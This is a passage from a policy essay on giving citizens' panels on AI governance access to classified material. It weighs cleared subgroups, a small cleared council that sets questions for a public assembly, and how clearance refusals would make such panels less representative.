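Still, trusting 12 fellow citizens is different from trusting the agency. The subgroup could tell the others whether the unclassified summary was fair and whether it left out anything important, without giving details. It could vote on that statement and publish the count. The panel could draw the subgroup by lot from the cleared members and replace it regularly to keep it from becoming a permanent elite.

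A related arrangement would separate the two groups from the beginning. Ostbelgien has a small permanent council that sets the agenda for temporary citizens' panels, which make recommendations to parliament (Carnegie UK, 2026). In the United States, a small cleared council could read the government's assessments, then choose questions for a larger assembly that worked only from public documents. The assembly would decide how much risk was acceptable, and the council would check whether officials had stayed within that limit. This is close to the division of labor that Xiyue recommends, and only the council would need clearances.

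The designs can also be combined. A panel might start with interim Secret clearances, build up a reserve pool during its first year, and send a subgroup to read Top Secret annexes when a summary seemed to lack detail. If speed is all that matters, the case for appointing people instead remains strong. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, without saying who might serve on it. He could fill such a board with people who already hold clearances and have them reading classified material within days, but the board would be much harder to present as the public's own check on the government.

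### Who would be missing

All of these designs would make the panel less representative of the country, because the people who drop out share certain traits. If officials refused everyone who had used illegal drugs in the past month, a panel of 100 would go from about 17 such people to none. If they refused four in ten naturalized citizens, the number on the panel would fall from about 10 to 6. Replacements can restore the balance of age, sex and region, but not of the traits that led to the refusals. Mei, the pharmacist who calls her parents in China, might be replaced by another woman in her forties from the same state, and the published statistics would show no change. Nobody has measured whether people who fail a clearance think differently about AI, and on many questions they may not. But recent immigrants and people in debt might well have distinctive views on surveillance, competition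 with China or automated lending, and a panel without them would be a weaker guide to what the public would accept. A sponsor could at least publish how many people withdrew, were refused or were still waiting, with broad reasons where the group was large enough to protect their privacy. It could also give those people seats in the unclassified assembly, where they could still vote on how much risk to accept without having access to the secrets.
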